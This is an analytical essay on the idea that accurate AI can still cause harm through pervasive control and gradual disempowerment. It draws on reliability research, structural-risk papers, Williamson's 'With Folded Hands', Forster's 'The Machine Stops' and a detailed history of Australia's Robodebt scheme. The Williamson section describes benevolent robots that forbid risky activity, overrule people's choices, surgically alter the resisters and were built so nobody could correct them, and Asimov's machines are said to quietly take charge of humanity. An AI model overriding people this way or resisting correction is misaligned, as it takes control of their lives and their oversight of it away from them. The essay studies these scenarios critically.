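# Can an AI system be dangerous because it works? Accuracy, pervasive control and gradual disempowerment

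## Two kinds of danger: systems that fail and systems that work

Most accounts of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) start with something going wrong, such as a false output, a goal the designers never intended, or an attacker who turns a system against its users. A smaller group of arguments holds that a system can be dangerous because it does its task without fault, which leads people to hand it more and more decisions until they have little say over their own lives and institutions. The name used here for these arguments, "perfect machine concern", is not an established technical term. The arguments come from fiction, economics and AI safety research, and they don't all make the same claim.

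Suppose a government replaces its welfare caseworkers with software that decides who receives benefits and how much. The software assumes that people earn the same amount every month as they did last month, so several thousand people with irregular earnings lose support they qualify for. Some borrow to cover the rent, and some appeal and win. An error causes the harm here, and the remedies are broadly familiar. The government can correct the rule, restore the payments and test the next version more thoroughly.

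Now suppose the software never makes that mistake or any other, so every decision matches the facts and the law. Because it works so well, the government extends it to housing, then to medical priority, job placement and school places. A claimant who dislikes where the system has put her can appeal, but she will lose because the decision was correct. She has no other office to apply to, and nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work by hand. She lives under pervasive control, which means that one set of systems shapes most of what she can do and she has no practical way to refuse, contest or leave them.

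Both offices are invented, and the faultless one is harder to believe in. If its rules are cruel, its only problem is bad law. The harm is then a specification error, a fault in an instruction that the system carries out correctly, and a legislature can amend the instruction. The perfect machine concern holds only if the claimant is badly placed even when she would have voted for each rule taken singly. Much of the dispute is about whether she is badly placed in that case.

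### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs match the truth or the correct decision. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was built or told to do, whether or not the task is a good one. The faulty welfare software is reliable but inaccurate because it applies the same wrong rule to every claimant.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or querying databases. One of their measures is outcome consistency. They run an agent on the same task many times and record the share of successes, $p$. The task's score is $(2p-1)^2$, and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0. An agent that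 always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. An agent that fails every task every time also has a consistency of 1, with an accuracy of 0%.

Consistency is one of four dimensions in their scheme. The others are robustness (whether performance holds when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety, which they define narrowly as how bad the failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

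Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim means something only alongside a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their definition of failure includes privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as well as wrong answers. It also covers cases where no single part has broken, such as when a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. But in the welfare office, the ministry writes the definition, and it is unlikely to list "claimants have nowhere else to go" among the failures. The software could pass a very demanding reliability test and still leave the claimant with nowhere else to go.

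Existing AI systems are far from faultless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. A perfect system is only the extreme case of the danger from systems that work. The danger requires a system good enough that people stop checking its output, which may happen well before it stops making errors.

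### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, people usually divided AI risk into accidents and misuse. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk covers people using AI unethically, for example by making deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio) for political disruption. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this split and argued that it left out structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and institutions around it, without any single fault or ill-intentioned user.

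Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but for this example it is enough that the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

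Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would prevent the harm. A more careful engineer may well prevent an accident, and denying one malicious person access may well prevent a misuse, but changing one agent's behaviour leaves a structural risk about as large as before. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

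The categories overlap in practice, because what looks like an accident can result partly from pressures on the engineers who built the system. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

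Later schemes keep the structural category under various names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe (2025), uses four areas, which are misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. The first remedy it lists for mistakes is to make the AI more capable. It defines structural risks but sets them aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to supply. That is a fair reason for a technical paper, but it means that a major laboratory's safety plan leaves others to do most of the work on the category closest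 to the perfect machine concern.

The term "structural" also has a weakness. In a comment on a LessWrong post, *why i hate the accident vs misuse ai x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That description doesn't quite fit the faultless welfare office. Ministers extended the software to housing and then to medicine, and a single decision could have stopped each extension. The risk became structural only later, once the caseworkers had gone and no single minister could easily reverse the expansion.

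Only a minority of people who catalogue AI risks still favor structural explanations. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and coded them by who causes the harm, whether it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and when it happens. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human causing an expected harm after deployment, which is roughly misuse. The next, at 14%, was an AI system causing an unexpected harm after deployment, which is roughly an accident.

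### The claim as a chain

Put in order, the perfect machine claim has four steps:

1. Accuracy makes a system worth using everywhere.
2. Trust removes the reason to check it.
3. Wide use removes the people whose consent or labour the institution needed.
4. Control then becomes hard to take back.

The step from accuracy to wide use is ordinary economics and needs little defence, although cost, law and habit can all slow it down.

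People can reasonably stop checking a system they trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, a tendency to trust outputs without enough scrutiny. That is a mistake, and training might reduce it. But suppose that in a welfare office a wrong decision costs £1,000, and a review costs £10 and always catches the error. Reviewing every case saves money only while the error rate is above 1%. Below that, an office that counts only costs should stop. This isn't over-reliance, which means accepting outputs without the checking that their actual error rate calls for. But when the reviewers leave, the office still loses people with the skill to judge a case and the standing to object to one.

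The claim about consent and labour rests on the view, summarised by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, cognition and consent to function. People can withhold their work, their custom or their votes. A caseworker who finds an instruction indecent, for example, can delay, strike or talk to a journalist. If AI substitutes for what people contribute, those checks may weaken. Arguments about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human work and judgment, build on this idea.

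On the difficulty of recovering control, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They found that systemic harms tend to accumulate, rarely have a single source, and include social changes that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Accumulation would explain why nobody calls a halt, since no single moment stands out as the time to do it. The researchers report what the literature describes without judging whether any of it is plausible.

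*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. In a survey of 272 specialists by Saeri and colleagues, run over three rounds in late 2025, those who rated the related risk of power centralisation gave it on average an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce it. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different events. The percentages summarise expert belief, not observed frequency, and do not show whether accuracy is the cause.

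Accuracy alone does not make a system dangerous. If a claimant could run the faultless welfare software at home, as a free program, to find out what the office owes her, it would be just as accurate and would make her stronger. The system that rules her life differs from that program in three ways, each of which people can grant or withhold. It has authority, because an institution treats its output as a decision. It has wide coverage, whereas a flawless system that governs only parking permits can be harmless. It also offers no exit, because she cannot appeal on the merits, switch to a rival provider or live reasonably well without it. A defender of accurate machines can accept all this and reply that the danger lies in what people grant the system. Someone who argues that a system can be dangerous because it works must show that accuracy tends to bring these conditions about, since people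 find it hard to refuse authority to a system that is always right.

### Three versions of the claim

People who worry about machines that work may have quite different losers in mind.

One version of the argument is that accurate tools give a ministry, an employer or a police force more power over everyone else, because it can see and decide without error. Somebody is in charge in this version, and the objection is to who it is. Slattery and colleagues classify this risk as power centralisation, and 23.5% of respondents in the expert survey ranked it among their top three concerns, behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

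In another version of the argument, accurate tools weaken the people who use them, who lose skill or confidence or get into the habit of asking before thinking. This can happen without anyone ruling over them, and the user may be perfectly content. The experts ranked the closest entry in the repository, over-reliance and unsafe use, eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

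The most far-reaching version is that accurate tools leave no human in control, not even rulers. Its closest entry, loss of human agency and autonomy, describes people delegating key decisions to AI, without reference to error. Failures of capability have a separate entry. This version is hard to reconcile with the worry about powerful owners, because it predicts that the minister who controls the welfare system will eventually be as unable to redirect it as the claimant is. Evidence that a tool has made its owner stronger supports the version about owners and, at least for now, counts against the version in which nobody is in control.

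### Three questions for any case

Does the harm depend on error? Would more accuracy raise it or lower it? Could the people affected reverse it?

Whether a harm is an error and whether more accuracy would prevent it are separate questions. In the earlier example, a review costs the office £10 and a mistake costs it £1,000. When the system's error rate is 2%, the office reviews every decision and no wrong ones stand. When the rate falls to 0.5%, the office reviews none, and 5,000 wrong decisions in a million stand. Those harms are all errors, yet greater accuracy produced them. The office's total cost falls from £10 million in reviews to £5 million in mistakes, so it can call the change an improvement even though 5,000 people who would previously have received the right decision now receive the wrong one. Further gains in accuracy would reduce that number, but it would reach zero only if the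 system made no errors.

A decision is reversible only if people can undo it in practice, and a legal right to undo it does not always give them that ability. In the office that makes mistakes, a claimant can win her appeal and a court can order repayment. In the faultless office, the legislature still has the formal power to switch the system off, but it would have to find and train several thousand caseworkers while payments stopped.

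## Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and the idea of the perfect machine

In 1947 the American science fiction writer Jack Williamson published the novelette "With Folded Hands" in *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading magazine in the field. It imagines something like the faultless welfare office, but run by robots instead of software and responsible for whole planets instead of claimants. The robots never malfunction and mean nobody any harm, but by the end the people in their care have nothing left to do.

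### Two days in Two Rivers

The main character, Underhill, sells household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. His androids are strong but stupid, and the one in his kitchen clears away dinner before the family has eaten it. Business is poor, and he owes money to the bank. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop selling "The Perfect Mechanicals", with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The robots inside call themselves humanoids and call the motto their Prime Directive. A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. One of them tells Underhill that they have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other worlds. It offers him a free home trial and says it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

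The takeover happens the next day, mostly through ordinary commerce. A humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office with a form that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its services. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, suggests that he consult his lawyer, and leaves the form on his desk. One of Underhill's three salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. A customer wants her money back for an android that does everything its guarantee promised, because she has now seen a humanoid. The bank has received a very large deposit from the institute, and it refuses Underhill another loan.

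Underhill drives home so upset that he goes through cross traffic, and the officer who catches up with him is a humanoid helping the police. It has no interest in punishing him, but explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that nobody will need a police force once every person is "completely supervised". The evening before, Underhill had whistled as he mended the screen on his kitchen door. Now another humanoid opens that door for him and reaches for his hat.

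The ban on risk follows from the directive, which requires the humanoids to guard people from harm but doesn't specify how much harm is tolerable. They therefore come to watch everything people do and forbid any activity that might hurt someone. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Humanoids*, the novel that followed the story, described the directive as ruling out anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm. They take away people who keep resisting and operate on their brains, which leaves them content.

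The inventor of the humanoids is Sledge, a ragged scientist who rents the apartment over Underhill's garage. He had discovered a new physical force, which led to a war that destroyed Wing IV. In his grief he built robots to protect people, and he made them impossible for humans to tamper with so that nobody could exploit them. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the central brain with a beam aimed at Wing IV, but they fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of his former life and says he is happy. In a passage quoted in Galaxy Press's *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, Underhill then tells the humanoid beside him that he is "perfectly happy" under the Prime Directive and that it won't have to operate on him. The humanoid drives him home, and he sits with his hands folded.

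None of the harm depends on a malfunction. Better humanoids would do more harm, because sharper senses would help them find more risks to remove. Underhill's androids, by contrast, were clumsy enough to spill soup, and they left the family plenty to do.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "perfect machine" comes from *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), which Larry McCaffery recorded at Williamson's home in the mid-1980s and *Science Fiction Studies* published in July 1991. Williamson recalled that his notes for the story gave its theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". The wording may therefore date from the 1940s, but the evidence for that is his memory some forty years later.

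Williamson gave McCaffery several origins for the idea. One was an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity, heat and radiation that he couldn't, which left Williamson with a sense of how inferior people are to machines in many ways. Another was the atomic bomb. He thought the story's emotional force came from his first three years, which he spent on a remote ranch in Mexico. The floor was mud and had scorpions on it, so his mother kept him in a crib long after he needed to get out and crawl. He understood her reasons, but still came away with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". He wasn't hostile to technology, though, and told McCaffery that people had become too pessimistic about it.

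Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared in full in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Asimov wanted to get away from stories in which robots turn on their makers. Williamson kept the benevolent robot, and his plot can be read as showing what happens when a robot takes the clause about inaction seriously.

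Writers who make similar arguments about AI use their own terms. Joshua Krook, whose argument is closest to Williamson's, writes about lost autonomy and putting humanity under a guardian.

### Forster's machine breaks down

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) also has people who depend on a machine for everything, but the disaster comes from the machine's failure. They live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. No one alive understands the whole of it. When faults appear, people complain, wait, and then get used to the bad air and the spoiled music. Eventually the repair equipment breaks down too, the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

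Forster's characters die because the Machine stops, and a more reliable one would have kept them alive. An engineer could take practical lessons from the story, such as building a backup and making sure that some people still know how to do repairs. Those lessons are no use in Two Rivers, where Sledge is trying to stop the humanoids.

The two stories do overlap. Kuno, the rebel in Forster's story, objects to the Machine long before it fails, because it has deprived people of the use of their bodies and any direct contact with one another. The deaths in the story result from the Machine's breakdown, but Kuno would presumably have the same complaint about a Machine that ran for ever.

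### Is the directive just badly written?

An engineer could reply that Williamson's story shows a bad instruction rather than a perfect machine. "Guard men from harm" sets no limit on the guarding and gives no weight to anything people value besides safety. On this view, nobody sensible would have given the robots that goal, and a better specification would fix the problem. Sledge also locked the robots against interference, so he couldn't correct his mistake when he noticed it.

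Williamson may have had some sympathy with this view. In a reader's comment on the Galaxy Press page, Richard Centner, a retired army major who knew him, recalls telling Williamson that the story was about tyranny with good intentions. Centner says Williamson seemed shocked and answered that it was about the danger of misused technology. This is one man's memory of an old conversation, and it does not fit well with Williamson's remark, quoted on the same page, about "the best possible machines, designed with the best of intentions".

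Suppose Sledge had worded the directive better, so that the humanoids step in only when an activity carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Underhill would regain some freedom. But if a drive across town carries a risk of one in twenty million, each drive falls below the threshold, while a year of 500 drives carries a risk of 25 in a million and exceeds it. The rule doesn't specify whether to count single drives or the yearly total, so the humanoids would have to choose. Sledge would also have to pick one threshold for everyone, from mountaineers to nervous parents, with no exception for someone who understands a risk and wants to take it anyway.

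Requiring consent looks more promising and would at least rule out the brain surgery. It would do much less to protect the town, because people already consent to most of the takeover. The salesman is glad to stop working, the customer wants the better robot, and the bank makes a sensible decision about a bad debtor. The humanoid in Underhill's office predicts that the free trial will make most people glad to sign the form. Underhill refuses to sign, but his business still collapses within a day.

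Sledge could also have told the humanoids to protect people's control over their own lives. They would then have to decide whether to let the salesman choose to give up his. If they did, human work would disappear from Two Rivers much as it did before. Stopping him would mean overruling a grown man for his own good. People could reasonably defend either policy, but a fixed rule enforced without exception would impose one of them on everybody.

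Three failed attempts to repair the directive don't prove that it can't be repaired, and the objection is correct about the worst things in the story. The surgery and the blanket ban on risk come from this particular directive, and a better one would prevent them.

The directive's wording doesn't explain Underhill's ruin, which needs only a better product, a rich competitor and neighbours who make reasonable choices. Nor does it explain why the directive can't be changed. The obvious protection against a bad directive is the ability to change it later, but someone has to hold that power. Sledge deliberately gave it up because he had watched people use his last discovery to destroy a planet, and anyone who can rewrite a robot's orders can send it to war. However he worded the directive, he had to choose between robots that people could misuse and robots that nobody could correct.

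### Is comfortable control a harm?

If the humanoids looked after the people of Two Rivers well and left their brains alone, they would be safe, fed and idle. Later writers would call this relative disempowerment, but it isn't obvious that anyone would have wronged the townspeople.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would suffer a loss that nothing could make up for, even if the machine acted in humanity's best interests. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of human tasks and eventually does them better than people can. People hand over one decision after another, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, until deciding for themselves means getting a worse result. Institutions then come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones, while people lose the skills they no longer use. Krook compares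 this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interest.

Krook defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without external control. He assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for losing it, and defends this assumption with the example of the "happy slave". Apologists for slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, claimed that enslaved people were happy. On that view, food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook answers that a captive's happiness is never real. He points to Stockholm syndrome, in which captives become attached to their captors, and to Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

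I think this example proves less than Krook needs.

Douglass was describing miserable people whom onlookers mistook for happy. His account is a good reason to distrust reports of contentment from anyone under another's power, including Underhill's desperate claim to be "perfectly happy". But if the happiness is false, the slave has had no reward, so the example can't show whether a real reward would be enough. Krook would need a captive who is truly happy and still worse off, and he says there are none. The comparison is also loose, because slaveholders used violence and took other people's labour for profit, while the AGI he imagines takes nothing for itself.

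A better argument starts from a definition Krook quotes in passing, that a free person is someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is unfree, however happy he is, because the master could sell him tomorrow. The definition only partly fits the humanoids. Their directive never changes, so Underhill needn't fear a change of mood, but he has no way to hold them to account.

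The main alternative is welfarism, the view that an arrangement is good or bad only because of how well people's lives go under it. A welfarist can make a good case for the humanoids. Underhill had wanted to build fission power plants but ended up selling robots because he had to take over the agency from his wife's alcoholic father. His wife, Aurora, was cleaning floors for lodgers to pay for their daughter's music lessons. Anyone who wants human drivers back on the road must also accept some deaths that humanoid drivers would prevent, and people who die lose their autonomy too. Asimov was fairly relaxed about this kind of bargain. In "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* published in 1950, machines that manage the world economy have quietly taken charge of humanity's future, and his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, suggests that this may be wonderful because it ends war.

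But welfarists don't have to approve of the humanoids. Underhill enjoyed mending that screen. If running his own life is part of what makes it go well, a competent guardian would let him keep his hammer, and the humanoids are bad at promoting welfare. Such a welfarist agrees with Krook that lost autonomy is a harm and disagrees only about whether anything can compensate for it. Everyday life seems to favour the welfarist, since people give up some autonomy whenever they take a job with a boss or follow a doctor's orders. Krook could reply that these losses are partial and that people can quit. But in his own scenario people also give up autonomy partially, one decision at a time, and gain a good deal from each decision. He would have to explain at what point the loss became too great for any benefit to compensate.

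Sledge's case is harder for the welfarist. If well-being is just feeling content, his operation succeeded. If it is getting what one wants, a welfarist can object that Sledge wanted to finish his work, but only by ranking his former wishes above his present ones. Williamson first meant to end *The Humanoids* from the viewpoint of people the robots had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. The ending he published was ambiguous, and he told McCaffery that no two reviewers from about 50 newspapers interpreted it the same way.

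Even a strict welfarist has reason to object to making the handover irrevocable. Suppose that a guardian system has a 90% chance of making life better by 10 units a year and a 10% chance of making it worse by 30. Over 50 years, an irrevocable handover is worth 300 units on average, so a welfarist should accept it if the only alternative is no handover. If people could leave after a bad first year, the average would rise to 447, because they would suffer the loss for one year instead of 50. The ability to leave is therefore worth 147 units, even without counting autonomy as valuable in itself. This holds only if people in the bad case can tell they are in it, which Sledge could not do after his operation.

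## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the accident model of risk

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. Many of these people owed nothing. The scheme closely resembles the faulty welfare office in the opening example, down to the mistaken assumption that people earn the same amount in every pay period. It was simpler than the technologies discussed in most debates about AI risk. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that it "was not technically an AI system". But it replaced officials' judgment with automatic decisions for hundreds of thousands of people, and a public inquiry later documented it in more than 990 pages.

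Robodebt fits the accident model of risk, which attributes harm to a fault or unintended behaviour that should be prevented, contained or repaired. Under this model, investigators identify the fault, trace how it led to harm, and find the barriers that should have stopped it. The people responsible then repair the system and compensate the victims.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents result from how a system's parts fit together rather than from a single fault. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't foresee, and tightly coupled if one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures that would do little harm alone can combine into a disaster. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a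 valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often. He doubted that more safety devices would always help, since each one adds complexity, and he thought that society should give up nuclear power.

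James Reason, a British psychologist, had more faith in layers of protection. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Some holes come from active failures, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe. Others come from latent conditions, such as a manager's decision years earlier to buy two drugs in similar packaging. Harm gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. If five layers each miss one fault in five, independently of the others, only one fault in 3,125 gets past all five. The calculation depends heavily on independence, because a common cause can open a hole in every layer at once.

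### From a yearly income to a false debt

Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. Her overview of the scheme, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officials used to look for overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared with those that employers had reported to the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove an overpayment, so each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, ask the employer for more detail.

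In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three earlier financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the package that included this measure to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums are in Australian dollars). The new system asked recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole financial year, in which case, Information Age explains, the system divided the figure by 26 to get a fortnightly income. If the average was more than the recipient could earn on a full benefit, the system treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment and raised a debt.

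Suppose a student works full time for ten fortnights over the summer and earns $1,560 in each. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight. She has received exactly what the law allows. But her employer has told the tax office only that she earned $15,600 that year. The system divides this by 26 to get $600 a fortnight, which is $200 above the threshold, and calculates that she was overpaid by $100 in each of her 16 fortnights on benefit. It raises a debt of $1,600 and can add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $1,760.

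The same calculation would give the right answer for someone who did earn $600 every fortnight. The method went wrong for people with irregular work, who are common among welfare recipients. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it was especially likely to misstate students' incomes, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Averaging was also unlawful. The Social Security Act 1991 based people's entitlements on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that support would reach them when they had little or no income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Act.

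The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. The website occasionally crashed. Fixing all of these problems would not have removed the student's $1,600 debt, because the department had built the system to divide her income by 26.

### How the error reached people

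A wrong estimate does little harm if someone checks it before acting on it. Under the old procedure, the department had to gather evidence that a debt existed. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof, so recipients had to show the debt didn't exist, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's own website had told them to keep their payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

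Many people never had a real chance to reply. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed that their yearly income was correct, without being warned that the system would average it. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

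The debt notices didn't explain how the government had calculated the debt. The government could deduct money from a person's current benefit, send in debt collectors or take their tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid, which ran a telephone line for people with Robodebt notices, found that many clients had felt pressured into repaying money they didn't owe. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

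Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Fewer people received refunds than notices, presumably in part because some never paid.

### Why the warnings failed

The department had warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By the time the proposal was ready for Cabinet a few weeks later, officials had left out any mention of averaging and falsely stated that how the government assessed income would not change.

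The full system went live in September 2016, without a proper evaluation of the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017, newspapers had run many stories about plainly wrong debts, and the main council of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining what averaging did. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked the people who complained.

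The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion supporting averaging but at first held back the 2014 advice. When he pressed for it, officials handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. Staff of the department under investigation contributed a good deal to his report of April 2017, which found that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. That June, a Senate committee recommended that the government put Robodebt on hold, according to a Victoria Legal Aid timeline, but the scheme continued.

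Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge a decision, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling for the person concerned and kept averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. In August 2018, a private law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

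The scheme's many layers of protection weren't independent. If they had been, such a long-running failure would have been very unlikely by Reason's arithmetic. But the departments running the scheme controlled much of the information that Cabinet and the Ombudsman relied on, and they could settle tribunal cases one at a time. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the government had been "gaming" the review process. Perrow's theory fits less well, because the central fault was simple, lawyers had spotted it before the launch, and the government had almost three years after the public outcry to stop the scheme.

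### How it ended

In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised the department that it couldn't prove the debt by averaging her income, which had varied from fortnight to fortnight. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on the method. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court matters, who said in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that her averaged income was no basis for a debt. In November 2019, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

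Compensation took much longer. People who had received Robodebt notices started a class action, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement that included $112 million in interest (JURIST, 2023). The claimants returned to court after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A court approved that agreement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government was still preparing a law to protect about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

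The Commission made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

### Suppose every debt had been correct

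The accident model explains a great deal about Robodebt, but we can see what it leaves out by imagining that every debt had been correct and lawful.

*Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*, a Substack post by tdunlop, argues that Robodebt would probably have been perfectly legal if the government had managed to amend the Act in 2015, and that the Commission's focus on legality obscured larger questions of policy and ethics. Under such an amendment, the student in the example would legally owe $1,600, and the system would be reliably enforcing an unjust law. The amendment would also have been hard to pass because, as Holmes noted, it would have changed people's entitlements years after they had received the money.

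A fairer test is to keep the law the same and suppose the department had known what each person earned in each fortnight. The student would then have no debt, and only people who had been overpaid would receive notices.

| Feature of Robodebt | If every debt were correct and lawful |
|---|---|
| False debts | Gone |
| Unlawful method | Gone |
| Penalties without proof of a breach | Gone |
| Recipient must disprove the debt | Remains, but nobody could succeed |
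| No official with discretion | Remains |
| Demands for money spent years ago | Remains for past years, avoidable for new payments |
| Monitoring of earnings | Remains and becomes more detailed |

The burden of proof determines who loses when the facts are uncertain. If the department's facts were always right, reversing the burden would never change a result. It would still matter to the recipient, because a correct notice looks just like a false one. She would have to either spend days collecting old payslips to check it or take the department's word. After a few such checks, she and her lawyer would sensibly stop looking.

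Discretion matters because a correct debt may not be worth collecting. Holmes questioned how many of the real overpayments were large enough to justify disrupting someone's life years later, and nobody knows how many were too small even to cover the cost of recovery. When compliance officers did the work, the department could review only 20,000 files a year, so it had to choose the ones that mattered most. At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, and because the checking was automated, the department no longer had to consider whether a case was worth an officer's time.

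Monitoring is the one harm in the table that greater accuracy makes worse. The actual scheme needed only a yearly total from each employer, while the correct version would need every recipient's earnings from each employer in every fortnight.

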